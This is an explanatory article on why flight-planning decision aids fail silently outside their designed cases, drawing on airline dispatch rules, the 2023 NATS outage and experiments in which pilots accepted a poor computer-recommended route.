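# Brittleness of Decision Aids When Events Fall Outside Their Designed Cases

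## Flight planners, dispatchers and the aids they use

A decision aid is software or a written procedure that proposes, ranks or prescribes actions for a person who remains responsible for the decision. Examples include a program that suggests routes to an airline pilot and the emergency checklist in the cockpit. An aid's designed cases are the situations its designers foresaw and built it to handle. Brittleness is a sharp drop in the quality of the aid's output outside those cases, often with no sign that anything is wrong.

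Airline flight planning is a useful place to study the problem. Computers propose routes, but by law the decision belongs to the captain and a dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground and shares responsibility for them.

### What a flight plan fixes and why it changes

A flight plan fixes the destination, the route, the altitude on each part of it and the fuel on board. The route is a chain of waypoints (named positions on the map), and a long flight can have 20 segments between them. Fuel largely determines how much freedom the crew has later. *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the minimum fuel for domestic airline flights as of July 2026. The aircraft needs enough to reach the destination, then fly to the most distant alternate (a backup airport the dispatcher lists before departure),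 then fly 45 minutes more at normal cruising consumption. The dispatcher can leave out the alternate only if forecasts show a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles from an hour before the planned arrival to an hour after.

Crews often change the flight plan in the air. Smith, Layton and McCoy (1990), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, list typical causes: turbulence, unexpected storms, changing winds, and other aircraft in the way. In one of their examples, a controller keeps a flight at about 25,000 feet instead of the planned 27,000. The crew works out how much more fuel and time this will take and accepts it. They then ask to climb to 33,000 feet earlier than planned, which is possible because burning the extra fuel has made the aircraft lighter.

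Most amendments to a flight plan are small. The crew fixes the immediate problem and assumes that another small fix will be available for the next one. Smith and colleagues think this normally works because the world is "friendly", meaning that reserve fuel keeps other airports within reach and a pilot in difficulty can ask for priority. The approach goes wrong when several minor problems each use up part of the reserve, and a series of reasonable decisions leaves the crew with few good options.

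### Who decides

The eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning a domestic flight, delaying it and releasing it for departure. During the flight, the dispatcher monitors its progress and passes on safety information. If either of them thinks the flight cannot continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel or redispatch it. The captain commands the aircraft throughout and may deviate from prescribed procedures as far as safety requires in an emergency that needs immediate action.

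Air traffic controllers' first priority is to keep aircraft apart and warn of dangers that show on radar, according to *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A crew that wants a new route or altitude therefore asks a controller for an amended clearance, and the controller checks the request against the other traffic.

These duties overlap on purpose. FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016) presents joint responsibility as a way to minimize decision errors. The captain and dispatcher both sign the dispatch release, and both must agree to any amendment. Smith and colleagues found that the work was divided less evenly in practice. Flight crews played the major part in noticing problems and did much of the replanning, while dispatchers and controllers often just reacted to the crew's proposals. Dispatchers were more likely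 to play a large part in a diversion, when a flight changes destination en route, than in a change of altitude to avoid turbulence.

### A storm on the route

Suppose a crew flying from San Francisco to Detroit learns of a line of thunderstorms across the Plains States. The main choice is whether to pass north or south of it. To compare the two detours, the crew needs the waypoints, altitudes and power settings for each, and must work out the fuel and arrival time from those. Computers do this tedious work well. In the experimental system that Smith and colleagues built, the pilot could sketch a northern detour on a map and have the computer fill in the waypoints and an "optimal" altitude profile.

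Such a program is designed to handle a storm with known winds around it. If there is also heavy turbulence along the northern detour, and the designers left turbulence out of the calculation, the program still produces a route, a fuel figure and an arrival time. These look just as they would for a good route, so the pilot can discover the fault only by checking the turbulence reports separately.

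Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, argue that this kind of failure occurs because designers cannot anticipate every scenario in which people will use the system. In their slides for *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Russell and colleagues describe sophisticated aircraft systems as "often brittle" and add that they "rarely degrade gracefully".

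### Recommendations, checklists and plays

Decision aids differ in how much their designers decide in advance. When an aid computes a recommendation, its designers have already chosen the method. The program takes current data on winds, weather and fuel, applies a formula that weighs fuel consumption against arrival time and perhaps turbulence, and returns the plan with the best score. It computes each plan anew, using the same factors and the same form of calculation.

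A written checklist leaves the crew much less to decide on the spot, because it sets out in advance the steps to take for a particular failure. Some of these procedures are legally binding. If a required instrument or piece of equipment fails en route, the dispatch rules in eCFR require the captain to follow the approved procedure in the airline's manual. If that procedure does not fit the situation, the captain can use the emergency authority described above to depart from it.

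A play is a prepared plan that an operator can call by name. It sets goals and divides the tasks between person and automation. The idea comes from team sports, and Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, explains it with the "Hail Mary" pass in American football, in which many players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name stands for a goal (gain a lot of ground) and a limited range of methods, so a running play would not count as a Hail Mary even if it gained the same ground. The play leaves open how many players run, which routes they take and who receives the ball.

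A supervisor can call a play by name alone and let the players do what they think best within it. The supervisor can also tune the play, for instance by telling four players which patterns to run. Tuning gives more control but takes more time and effort than calling the name, which is very fast, and the supervisor can choose between them each time.

The same arrangement works with software as the subordinate. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning uncrewed combat aircraft missions. An operator who chose the play "Airfield Denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software could then complete a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections. An operator with more time could go into the subtasks and specify, for example, whether the aircraft should approach in formation or dispersed.

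Miller's conditions for this are that the supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome and knows the subordinate's limits well enough to stay within them or to give more explicit instructions when in doubt. Human players do much of this without being told, because they share a background of goals and conventions that no playbook spells out. A quarterback who cannot pass may run with the ball instead, because he knows that the team wants to gain ground. The control systems that Miller connected to plays had a much more limited background, consisting of default behaviors such as returning an aircraft to a set point when it loses its control signal. Miller wanted designers to extend this background so that software would, for example, warn the supervisor before starting a play that would run the fuel low.

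### Why NASA took up plays

NASA took up plays through research on reduced-crew operations, in which an airliner flies with one pilot in the cockpit instead of two. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues recount in *Human-Automation Teaming* that the work began with a meeting of specialists, who repeatedly raised two difficulties. A single pilot would have to cope with the workload, and the flight would lose the redundancy that the second pilot provides and certification requires. The specialists converged on automation in the aircraft and support from people outside it. NASA's researchers placed that outside support in a ground station, where one operator follows and supports many flights.

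Assigning one ground operator to each aircraft would mostly move the second pilot out of the cockpit, and Battiste and colleagues state that the scheme could be cost-effective only if each operator handled more than one flight. In an early experiment with 18 two-pilot crews, when a captain asked the ground for help, the operator concentrated on that aircraft and stopped rerouting the others. Airline dispatchers have the same difficulty today, since one dispatcher may monitor several flights. The FAA advises airlines to have procedures for transferring that dispatcher's other flights to a colleague in an emergency.

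A later version of the ground station gave one operator 30 aircraft to monitor. Software alerted the operator to bad weather on the route, departures from the cleared path and trouble at the destination airport. The station offered 13 plays for unusual events. Calling a play started NASA's diversion planner with preset priorities and opened a checklist that showed the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. A fault in either the planner's recommendation or the checklist could therefore spoil the play.

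The appeal of plays is clearest when many flights need attention at once. Ho, Johnson, Panesar and colleagues (2017), in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station*, give the example of an airport closure. The operator calls a play, and the software works out which tasks it involves, such as finding diversion airports and sending new routes to the aircraft. They designed the software to do some of those tasks by itself when that was safe and appropriate. In the version that Battiste and colleagues describe, the operator always had to execute the recommendation. Operators had a lot to handle in either case, since the test scenarios of Brandt and colleagues lasted about 50 minutes and contained roughly 40 aircraft and six unusual events.

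### Assessing, generating and evaluating

In this kind of planning, a person or computer assesses the situation, generates options, and evaluates them. People move back and forth between these three stages, but it helps to distinguish them because mistakes in each look different.

A pilot whom Smith and colleagues interviewed described a failure of assessment. Bad weather closed Cleveland as a flight approached, so the crew diverted to Columbus, their scheduled alternate. When they arrived, the controller told them that construction had cut their intended runway to half its normal length. They didn't have enough fuel left to circle and land on another runway, so they made a successful emergency landing on the shortened one. Notices about the construction had been available, but the crew had not checked them because they assumed that a scheduled alternate would be usable.

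Failing to generate options was more common and usually less serious. Crews in the simulator often found one satisfactory solution and never considered others that might have been better. One crew evaluated its choice poorly when it settled on Toledo after Detroit had closed. Toledo looked reasonable at first, but the weather in the area was doubtful and fuel was falling, and the crew never asked whether they could still go elsewhere if they couldn't land at Toledo either.

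An aid can help at any of these points. An alert helps with assessment, a list of possible airports supplies options, and an estimate of fuel and arrival time helps to evaluate them. A complete recommendation does all of this. A program that recommends a route has already applied its designers' choices about which conditions count, which routes to compare and how to score them, and the user may see none of those choices.

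### The person in the loop

The usual safeguard against a brittle aid is a person "in the loop", who sees its output and makes the final decision. US law gives the captain and the dispatcher this role. Smith and colleagues gave an engineering argument for it in 1990. Designers can give a program error detectors and knowledge of its limits, so that it can detect some situations it can't handle. But they will probably overlook some of the knowledge it needs to do this, much as they overlook some of the situations. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended keeping people actively engaged in the planning and trying to ensure that they consider the important data as well as the computer's recommendation.

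That is more demanding than giving someone the right to say no, and the same report raised two doubts about it. A planner may not understand what the computer takes into account, and so may trust it at the wrong moment. Even a planner who understands the program well may fail to notice that the present situation lies outside its scope. The turbulence on the northern detour illustrates the second doubt, since a captain who knows that the program ignores turbulence still has to think of checking for it when the plan on the screen looks finished. Smith's group went on to test whether airline pilots and dispatchers make such checks when the plan is a bad one.

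## Why a planning aid meets cases it was not built for

Unforeseen situations are only one cause of brittleness. In their 1997 paper, Smith and colleagues give three others. Designers may oversimplify the task on purpose, because a better model would cost too much, take too long or exceed what the technology can do. They may fail to predict how their program will behave in certain situations. Or someone may make a mistake when programming a sound design. These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. For instance, careful testing can find a coding error, but nobody can write a test for a situation they have not thought of.

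A 1991 progress report by Smith and colleagues illustrates how much a flight planner would have to foresee. A description of the problem includes the aircraft's position, speed, weight and approved plan, the current and forecast weather on every possible route, and the uncertainty of those forecasts. It also includes passenger connections, crew availability, the state of each usable airport, and similar information about other aircraft that might get in the way. Some of these facts look constant until something breaks. An engine failure, for example, changes the aircraft's fuel consumption and maximum altitude. If a planner stores both as fixed numbers, it will keep computing routes for an undamaged aircraft after the engine fails.

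The same report raises the question of what happens if a pressurization fault keeps the aircraft below its normal altitudes, or if the passengers have just had lunch (presumably a reason to avoid turbulence). Designers can start to deal with such situations once they have listed them. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) points out that designers could design for unknown situations if they knew of them.

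Some planning aids meet cases they were not built for because their designers deliberately simplified the problem. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe two older planners that left out factors that matter in flight planning. OPTIM, from 1983, found an economical altitude profile for a route the user had already chosen. It accounted for winds and temperatures but not for storms or turbulence. Diverter, from 1990, helped choose an airport for a diversion. It scored the runways, airfields and routes separately and recommended the airport with the highest combined score. The score did not include passenger connections. Users could change the weights of the factors but could not add one, so a dispatcher had no way to make Diverter account for connections.

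A narrow program can still be useful. According to the 1991 report, a planner that minimizes only fuel or only time forces the user to take an active part, because it leaves the user to consider turbulence.

Designers can also choose every rule themselves and still be surprised by what the rules do together. Woods (2019), in slides on complexity, describes a system that "does what it is designed to do", but not what the designer intended. The program that Layton and colleagues tested shows how this could happen. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it proposed a risky route between two severe storms if the user ruled out all turbulence and precipitation, and a better route to the west if the user allowed a little of both. A designer who had not tried this case would probably expect stricter limits to give a safer route. The researchers picked it because they knew the program would do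 badly on it.

Users are at least as hard to predict as programs. Layton and colleagues expected that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not realize that one of their own test cases would show the effect. They concluded that general predictions are not enough, and that designers need to work through particular scenarios in detail and then watch people use the system.

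Faulty implementation caused one of the best-documented recent failures in flight planning. On August 28, 2023, software at NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, stopped processing flight plans. The software converts the plans that airlines file into a format that the UK system can use. It does not propose routes, so it is not a decision aid. It had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018 without causing a delay. According to the final NATS report, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (2024), the plan that stopped it was for a transatlantic flight and had six attributes involving two waypoints with identical codes. The local news site About Manchester identified the waypoints as Devil's Lake and Deauville, both coded DVL. The software would have processed the plan normally if any one of the six attributes had been absent.

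The NATS requirements included logic that would have dealt with the problem, but the manufacturer left it out of the code by mistake. Testing did not reveal the omission because nobody had thought to test that combination. If a flight plan had 50 yes-or-no attributes (an invented number), testers would have almost 16 million possible sets of six to consider. A coding error can therefore go unnoticed through a long test program and years of use if it matters only in a situation the testers did not foresee.

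### A correct calculation and a bad plan

A planner can also give bad advice when its code has no errors and it finds exactly what the designers asked for. An optimizer scores each plan with a formula called a cost function and picks the plan with the lowest value. OPTIM's cost function combined the price of fuel and the price of time with the aircraft's weight, speed, thrust, drag and rate of fuel use.

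Anything missing from a cost function has no effect on which plan the optimizer selects. If a smooth altitude profile and a rough one use the same fuel and take the same time, OPTIM scores them equally. If the rough one saves a few pounds of fuel, OPTIM will recommend it. Running the optimizer for longer or on a faster computer does not help, since it has already found the minimum of the formula.

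Forecasts cause a different problem. The model includes the relevant quantity, but the program treats a prediction of it as fact. Suppose a planner has to choose between an eastern route through a gap between two storms and a western route around both. The numbers below are invented, and "cost" stands for fuel, delay and risk together. The gap is forecast to stay open, but the actual probability that it will close is 0.3.

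| Route | Cost if the gap stays open | Cost if the gap closes | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East | 100 | 400 | 190 |
| West | 130 | 130 | 130 |

A planner that treats the forecast as certain compares only the costs that apply if the forecast is right, which are 100 for the eastern route and 130 for the other. It therefore recommends the eastern route. But the forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the eastern route costs 400. The expected cost of the eastern route, meaning its average over many such flights, is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 400 = 190, compared with 130 for the route the planner rejected.

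If p is the probability that the gap closes, the eastern route has an expected cost of 100 + 300p, which equals the western route's 130 when p is 0.1. At any higher probability the planner should take the western route, even when the forecast is still much more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold is lower when the failure would be worse. If a closed gap cost 1,000 instead of 400, the planner should switch once p passed about 0.03.

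The choice of route also depends on what the crew can do later. Suppose they could fly toward the gap, see that it was closing and turn west in time, for a total cost of 180. The eastern route's expected cost would then be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 180 = 124, slightly lower than the cost of going west from the start. Pilots do think this way. One pilot quoted in the 1991 report preferred to pass west of a storm because it left "a lot more options", and another wondered about a forecast, "how reliable is it?"

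The program used by Layton and colleagues had this fault. It searched for routes on the forecast map and "treated forecasts as reality", so it recommended the gap between the storms on the way to San Antonio. The 1991 report had already listed uncertain forecasts among the things a designer might leave out simply because there was no way to include them. Smith and colleagues describe one proposal for including them, a 1989 design for a flight replanner with a separate module for weighing conflicting reports, but it existed only as a paper mockup.

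Adding probabilities to the planner would fix the example above if the probabilities were about right. If the program put the chance of closure at 0.05 when it was really 0.3, it would calculate an expected cost of 115 for the eastern route and still recommend it. The user would also have more reason to believe the answer, because the program had apparently allowed for uncertainty.

### Handing over and carrying on

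When a planning aid reaches a case it cannot handle, it may stop, show a warning or hand control to a person (a declared mismatch), or it may keep giving advice as usual (a silent mismatch).

The test program built by Smith's group declared some mismatches but not others. It warned the user if no route met the user's limits on turbulence and precipitation, or if an aircraft would run out of fuel before its destination. But if a route met the limits on the forecast map, the program displayed it in the normal way, however doubtful the forecast was.

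Battiste and colleagues draw a related distinction between conditions that engineers could not find a way to handle and conditions they did not foresee. For the first kind, the manual typically tells the operator to take over, as when the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. This distinction often does not predict whether a mismatch will be declared or silent. OPTIM's designers knew they had left out turbulence, but the program still produced an altitude profile without warning about it. At NATS, nobody had foreseen the combination of six attributes, yet the software shut itself down when it built a route it could not process further.

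NATS considers the shutdown correct because it prevented inaccurate information from reaching a controller. If the software had guessed which DVL the flight plan meant and carried on, a wrong guess would have created a silent mismatch, which could have been much more dangerous.

When a planning aid flags a case it cannot handle, people still have to do the work. NATS staff had to enter flight plans by hand from 8:32 in the morning, which was far slower, and NATS had to restrict traffic. Engineers restored automatic processing six hours later. About three quarters of the planned flights operated that day, but About Manchester reported that over 700,000 passengers were affected. The software's log recorded when the problem had occurred but did not identify the flight plan responsible, so staff could not remove that plan from the queue and process it by hand. A more specific message might have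 limited the disruption to one flight.

In both cases that Battiste and colleagues describe, operators suddenly face a difficult situation, often with little understanding of how they got there. If the aid warns them, they at least know about it, but in a silent mismatch they have to find out from another source.

### Detecting an unfamiliar case

The simplest way to make a planning aid warn users of more mismatches is to add a check for each known danger. Layton and colleagues suggested an alert for routes that might pass too close to a developing problem. Alternatively, the program could withhold such routes, which would make its suggestions more conservative. Either version would probably have caught the route through the gap between the storms. Neither would have helped the crew who diverted to Columbus and found half the runway closed for construction, because a check on distance from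 a storm would not detect the closure. Layton and colleagues also warned that users might fixate on the routes that remained after others were withheld, and fail to notice that all of them were poor or that the computer had missed a better one.

A planner can also test its recommendation by repeating the calculation with slightly different inputs. Weather services already produce ensemble forecasts, which are sets of predictions from slightly different starting conditions. In the invented example, the gap might close in three of ten forecasts, so the planner would recommend the eastern route seven times and the western route three times. It could show the user this split. The method tests only the inputs that the designers choose to vary. If every run assumes that the destination's runway is open, the results will not reflect the chance that it is closed.

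Models that learn from past cases need a more general way to recognize unfamiliar cases, since their designers do not list the cases one by one. One common method is to measure how far a new case lies from the training examples, usually in terms of the features the model has learned to use. Another is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. A third is conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. That guarantee holds on average over cases that resemble the ones used to calibrate it, so it is weakest when something new has happened.

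These methods are useful because nobody has to specify the unfamiliar situation in advance. A route across a region with no training data may well trigger a warning even if no designer considered that region. The methods are less reliable when a case looks ordinary but differs in one important respect. Each of the six attributes at NATS could have been common on its own, in which case a detector that examined them separately would have found nothing unusual. Several models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so that their outputs agree.

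No detection method can use information the program does not receive. If the inputs omit turbulence, they are identical for a calm day and a rough day with the same winds, storms and fuel. A distance measure gives both days the same score, and the models have the same level of agreement on both. The designers' choice of inputs therefore limits the detector as well as the planner.

Detectors are also limited in practice because unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one flight in 1,000 falls outside a planner's designed cases, and that a detector flags 95 percent of such flights but also 5 percent of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 flights, it would flag about 50 ordinary flights and usually the one unfamiliar flight. About 98 percent of the warnings a dispatcher investigated would be false alarms. Raising the threshold for a warning would reduce the false alarms,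 but the detector would also miss more unfamiliar flights.

Checking an aid's output can sometimes work better than checking its input. The NATS software did not need to detect that the flight plan was unusual, because the route it had built failed at the next step. A planner can likewise reject a route that needs more fuel than the aircraft carries or ends at an airport with no usable runway, whatever unforeseen event led to it. The eastern route in the storm example would pass such tests because it is complete, flyable and within the fuel limit, so someone has to doubt the forecast to see what is wrong with it.

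## The flight-planning experiments with pilots and dispatchers

In the early 1990s, Smith's group tested whether airline professionals would catch a bad route when a planning program recommended one. They asked 30 pilots, and later 27 dispatchers, to replan the same four flights. Each participant used one of three versions of the program, which differed in how much of the planning the computer did. For one flight, the researchers knew in advance that the computer would recommend a poor route.

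### The Flight Planning Testbed

The group built a program for this purpose, the Flight Planning Testbed. It grew out of a simulator study of five airline crews, according to Smith, Layton and McCoy in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*. The program simulated the speeds and fuel consumption of a Boeing 757 so that its figures would match pilots' expectations.

The testbed ran on a Macintosh with two color monitors. One showed a map of the continental United States with the aircraft and its possible routes. Users could add clouds, radar returns, fronts and winds to the map, zoom in on a region, and switch between the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other monitor showed a flight log, a spreadsheet with the arrival time, remaining fuel, altitude and a one-word turbulence rating for each segment of a route. Below the log, users could compare the total time, distance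 and remaining fuel for up to four routes.

All participants had these displays. The three versions differed in who came up with the routes:

- In the sketching-only version, the user drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another. The computer filled in the altitudes and speeds that would burn the least fuel, and calculated when the aircraft would arrive and how much fuel it would have left.
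- The constraints version also had a search function. The user set a destination and the maximum acceptable turbulence and precipitation, and the computer looked for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. For this first proposal it allowed no turbulence and no precipitation at all.

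Users of every version could sketch, so a pilot who disliked the computer's route could always draw another.

The pilots were volunteers from eight major airlines, all men, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Smith and colleagues randomly assigned ten of them to each version. Each session took three hours, about half of it training. The pilots thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers videotaped them. Afterwards, the researchers asked each pilot to evaluate the full range of possible routes for each flight, including routes he had not considered. They found no apparent relationship between a pilot's choices and his experience with aircraft or computers.

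Layton and colleagues thought that pilots who had to sketch their own routes might miss the most efficient one, because there are so many ways around a large storm. They thought that pilots who received a suggested route might look at fewer alternatives and forget that the forecast could be wrong.

### Case 1: Portland to Northbrook

In the first case, the aircraft is five minutes out of Portland on its way to Northbrook, near Chicago, and a solid line of thunderstorms lies across its route. The storms reach 37,000 feet and the aircraft can climb only to 33,000, so it can't fly over them. A gap between two of the storm cells is forecast to close, so the pilot has to fly around the storms.

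All 30 pilots went north, which was more direct than the original route, but they differed in how far they stayed from the storm. The computer's route passed fairly close to it. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints version chose that route, as did nine of the ten with the automatic version, but only two of the ten with the sketching-only version did. Six of the other eight sketching-only pilots stayed farther north in case the storm didn't move as forecast.

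If the version of the program made no difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up in fewer than 4 of every 1,000 such experiments (chi-square test, p < 0.004). This is the clearest evidence in the study that the program's design changed what pilots chose.

The researchers considered all of these routes reasonable, so this is not evidence that the suggestions did any harm. Two of the sketching-only pilots wasted fuel by leaving the original route at a later waypoint than they should have. The computer's search found the better turning point for the pilots who used it.

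The pilots who were given a suggested route checked it in less detail. Only five of the ten pilots using the automatic version displayed the jet routes, the airways that connect the waypoints, compared with nine in the constraints group and all ten in the sketching-only group (p < 0.013). The other five saw the suggested route only as a line on a map, without the other airways they could have taken at each point.

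### Case 2: Oakland to Joliet

The second flight is eight minutes out of Oakland, California, bound for Joliet, Illinois, with another solid line of storms on its route. This time the pilot could plausibly detour north or south. The southern storm cell looks smaller on the map, so the southern detour looks shorter.

The two detours were almost the same length, but the northern one was better because it had a tailwind and the southern one had a headwind. The southern routes that pilots chose required about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

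The computer's suggestions clearly helped pilots avoid the slower southern route. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots, who got no suggestions, went south, compared with one in the constraints group and none in the automatic group (p < 0.044). Three of the sketching-only pilots had not looked at the map of winds, so they didn't know about the headwind.

The program may have been partly lucky, though. Smith and colleagues describe its search as looking for the shortest route within the user's limits. If that is how it worked, the wind played no part in the choice between two detours of nearly equal length. (In their 1991 progress report, Smith and colleagues describe the function as minimizing fuel, in which case the wind would have counted.)

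The pilots' own checking would not have made up for this. Seven of the ten pilots in the constraints group never displayed the winds, more than in the sketching-only group. Most of them ended up on the better route without seeing why it was better. If the program had proposed the southern route instead, they would have had little basis for objecting.

### Case 3: Cheyenne to San Antonio

The researchers designed the third case to be hard. The aircraft has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and storms are scattered over a large area in between. Their tops range from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, and they are forecast to move north and slightly east and merge. The researchers based this realistic weather on data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

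On this flight, the program recommended flying through the gap between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, so the gap could easily have closed. The eastern route through it also passed very close to the forecast position of an intense storm cell. A western route avoided the gap but had some moderate turbulence in its last third.

Pilots with the automatic version saw the eastern route immediately. Pilots with the constraints version saw it only if they ruled out all turbulence and precipitation. The sketching-only pilots got no suggestion. Their final choices were:

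| Version | Chose the eastern route | Chose another route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sketching only | 1 | 9 |
| Constraints | 3 | 7 |
| Automatic | 4 | 6 |

The study's best-known statement, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", is based on these counts. It compares four pilots in the automatic group with one in the sketching-only group. If one more sketching-only pilot had gone east, the ratio would have been two to one.

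Smith and colleagues give no significance test for this result. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of 0.30 for four out of ten against one out of ten. A difference at least this large would occur in about 30% of such experiments even if the two versions were equally good. The 40% figure is also imprecise, because results from ten pilots are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. The final choices in Case 3 therefore don't establish that the automatic version led more pilots into the gap. The argument that it did also depends on Case 1, where the suggestions had a much clearer effect, and on what the pilots said while they worked.

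In the constraints group, three of the ten pilots chose the eastern route, but at least one of the ten probably never saw the computer propose it. He allowed light turbulence and precipitation from the start, received the western route and took it. Among the pilots who did see the computer recommend the eastern route, the share who accepted it may have been closer to the automatic group's 40%. If so, pilots accepted the recommendation about as often when they asked for it as when the computer gave it automatically.

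The count for this group also changed without explanation. Smith and colleagues' 1991 progress report, written before the last few pilots had taken part, gave the count for the constraints version as zero out of nine. One more pilot could have raised that to at most one out of ten, but the final figure is three. Presumably the researchers reclassified some choices or replaced some pilots. The report's counts for the other two versions, one out of seven and four out of ten, fit the final figures.

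The four pilots who chose the eastern route while using the automatic version all concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor route. They had the knowledge to reject it but didn't apply that knowledge in time, so lack of expertise does not explain the bad choices.

#### The pilot who found the gap by himself

One sketching-only pilot chose the eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He had zoomed in on the area around Denver with the forecast weather displayed, saw moderate storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, and headed farther east to avoid them. The map of current weather, which was the relevant one so early in the flight, showed no storms there. Several other pilots made the same mistake and seemed unaware of which map they were looking at.

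From then on he chose one waypoint at a time. From Pueblo he preferred Amarillo to Tucumcari because Amarillo was farther from a storm. He then went on to Wichita Falls, which took him between the two severe storms. Each step looked sensible on its own, but he never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. When the researchers asked him in the debriefing, he said the western route was clearly preferable.

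This pilot did all of the route-finding himself and still ended up in the gap. Smith and colleagues conclude that "avoid excessive automation" is too simple a principle, because designers and users both make mistakes and a good design has to allow for both kinds of mistake.

Other sketching-only pilots avoided the gap but needed more time or fuel. Two made six attempts at a route before they settled on one. One flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the western route. Another said he would rather have waited on the ground for the weather to clear. He considered flying over the storms, saw that they were too high, and eventually chose a route far to the west. He accepted the extra fuel because the route kept Albuquerque, El Paso and Dallas available as alternative destinations.

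### Case 4: Albuquerque to New Orleans

In the last case, a single storm near Dallas is moving slowly northeast, and the aircraft is 19 minutes out of Albuquerque. The northern detour is a little shorter, but it passes downwind of the storm, and pilots normally try to pass upwind. The southern detour uses 368 pounds more fuel (about 2%) and takes three minutes longer. A pilot could also stay on the original route and climb over the storm, with some turbulence.

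| Version | North | South | Original route, higher altitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sketching only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Constraints | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Automatic | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The computer recommended a northern route. The automatic group chose it slightly more often than the others did, but the difference is too small to mean much. Layton and colleagues suggest that the version mattered less here because there were far fewer plausible routes.

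The main finding from this case was that experienced pilots disagree about which detour to take. One pilot using the sketching-only version drew both detours, decided that either would work, and took the northern one because it used less fuel. A pilot using the constraints version asked the computer for a route twice and got the northern one both times. He then thought through how the forecast might be wrong and chose the southern one to be sure of avoiding the storm. The researchers don't consider either pilot mistaken.

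In Case 2 the computer correctly identified the faster route, which is a question of fact. In Case 4 its recommendation in effect set how much fuel some extra safety was worth, a judgment that the captain and dispatcher are supposed to make. Layton and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to let people explore their own routes even when the computer suggests one.

### How much the pilots explored

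It would be natural to guess that the pilots who accepted the gap in Case 3 simply took what the computer offered. The records show otherwise. The researchers counted how many pilots in each group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, for example both north and south of a storm:

| Flight | Sketching only | Constraints | Automatic | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 | < 0.01 |
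| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 | not significant |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 | < 0.022 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 | < 0.142 |

In the table, the results for the first flight fit the prediction that suggestions discourage exploration, but those for the flight to San Antonio show the opposite. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups, yet four of the ten still chose the bad route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation, at least in the sense of blind acceptance. They looked for the cause in how the pilots compared the routes, which they reconstructed from what the pilots said aloud.

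These results also undermine a simple way for an airline to check whether its dispatchers are using a planner responsibly, which is to record how often they try an alternative before accepting its recommendation. The automatic group would have scored very well on that measure on the one flight where the recommendation was poor.

The numbers for the automatic group rise from zero on the first flight to four on the second and nine on each of the last two. Differences between the flights may explain the rise, since the computer's first suggestion was good and its third was not. But because all the pilots worked through the cases in the same order, the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that they explored more as they got used to the program.

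### The dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) then ran the same experiment with airline dispatchers and described it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, which has almost the same title as the 1994 article about the pilots. The group planned for 30 dispatchers, and 27 took part. The researchers wanted to know when the computer's suggestions improved or worsened the dispatchers' planning, and how the suggestions changed their thinking. They also asked how well dispatchers recognize that a flight needs a new plan and how well they find one.

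There was reason to expect a different result, because dispatchers plan routes for a living, at a desk with a computer, while pilots spend most of their working time on other things. That experience could make dispatchers quicker to see what is wrong with a computed route. It could also make them more inclined to accept one, if the routes they get at work are nearly always good.

In their 1997 paper, Smith and colleagues combined the results for 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots and concluded that, for both groups, a recommendation that appears early, while people are still working on the problem, can change how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. The paper's summary doesn't give separate acceptance rates, so it doesn't show whether dispatchers or pilots were better at resisting the bad route. Because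 the conclusion covers both groups, the effect is less likely to be peculiar to pilots, for whom planning a whole route at a computer was an unusual task.

It also matters for the rule that the captain and dispatcher must both agree to an amended flight plan. Only the pilots' acceptance rate is known, but suppose dispatchers would also accept the eastern route 40% of the time, as pilots using the automatic version did. If the captain and dispatcher judged the route independently, both would accept it only 16% of the time. But if they see the same recommendation from the same program, they are likely to be misled on the same occasions, and both could accept it as much as 40% of the time. The experiments tested each person alone, so they provide no direct evidence about pairs.

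### Four cases in a simulator

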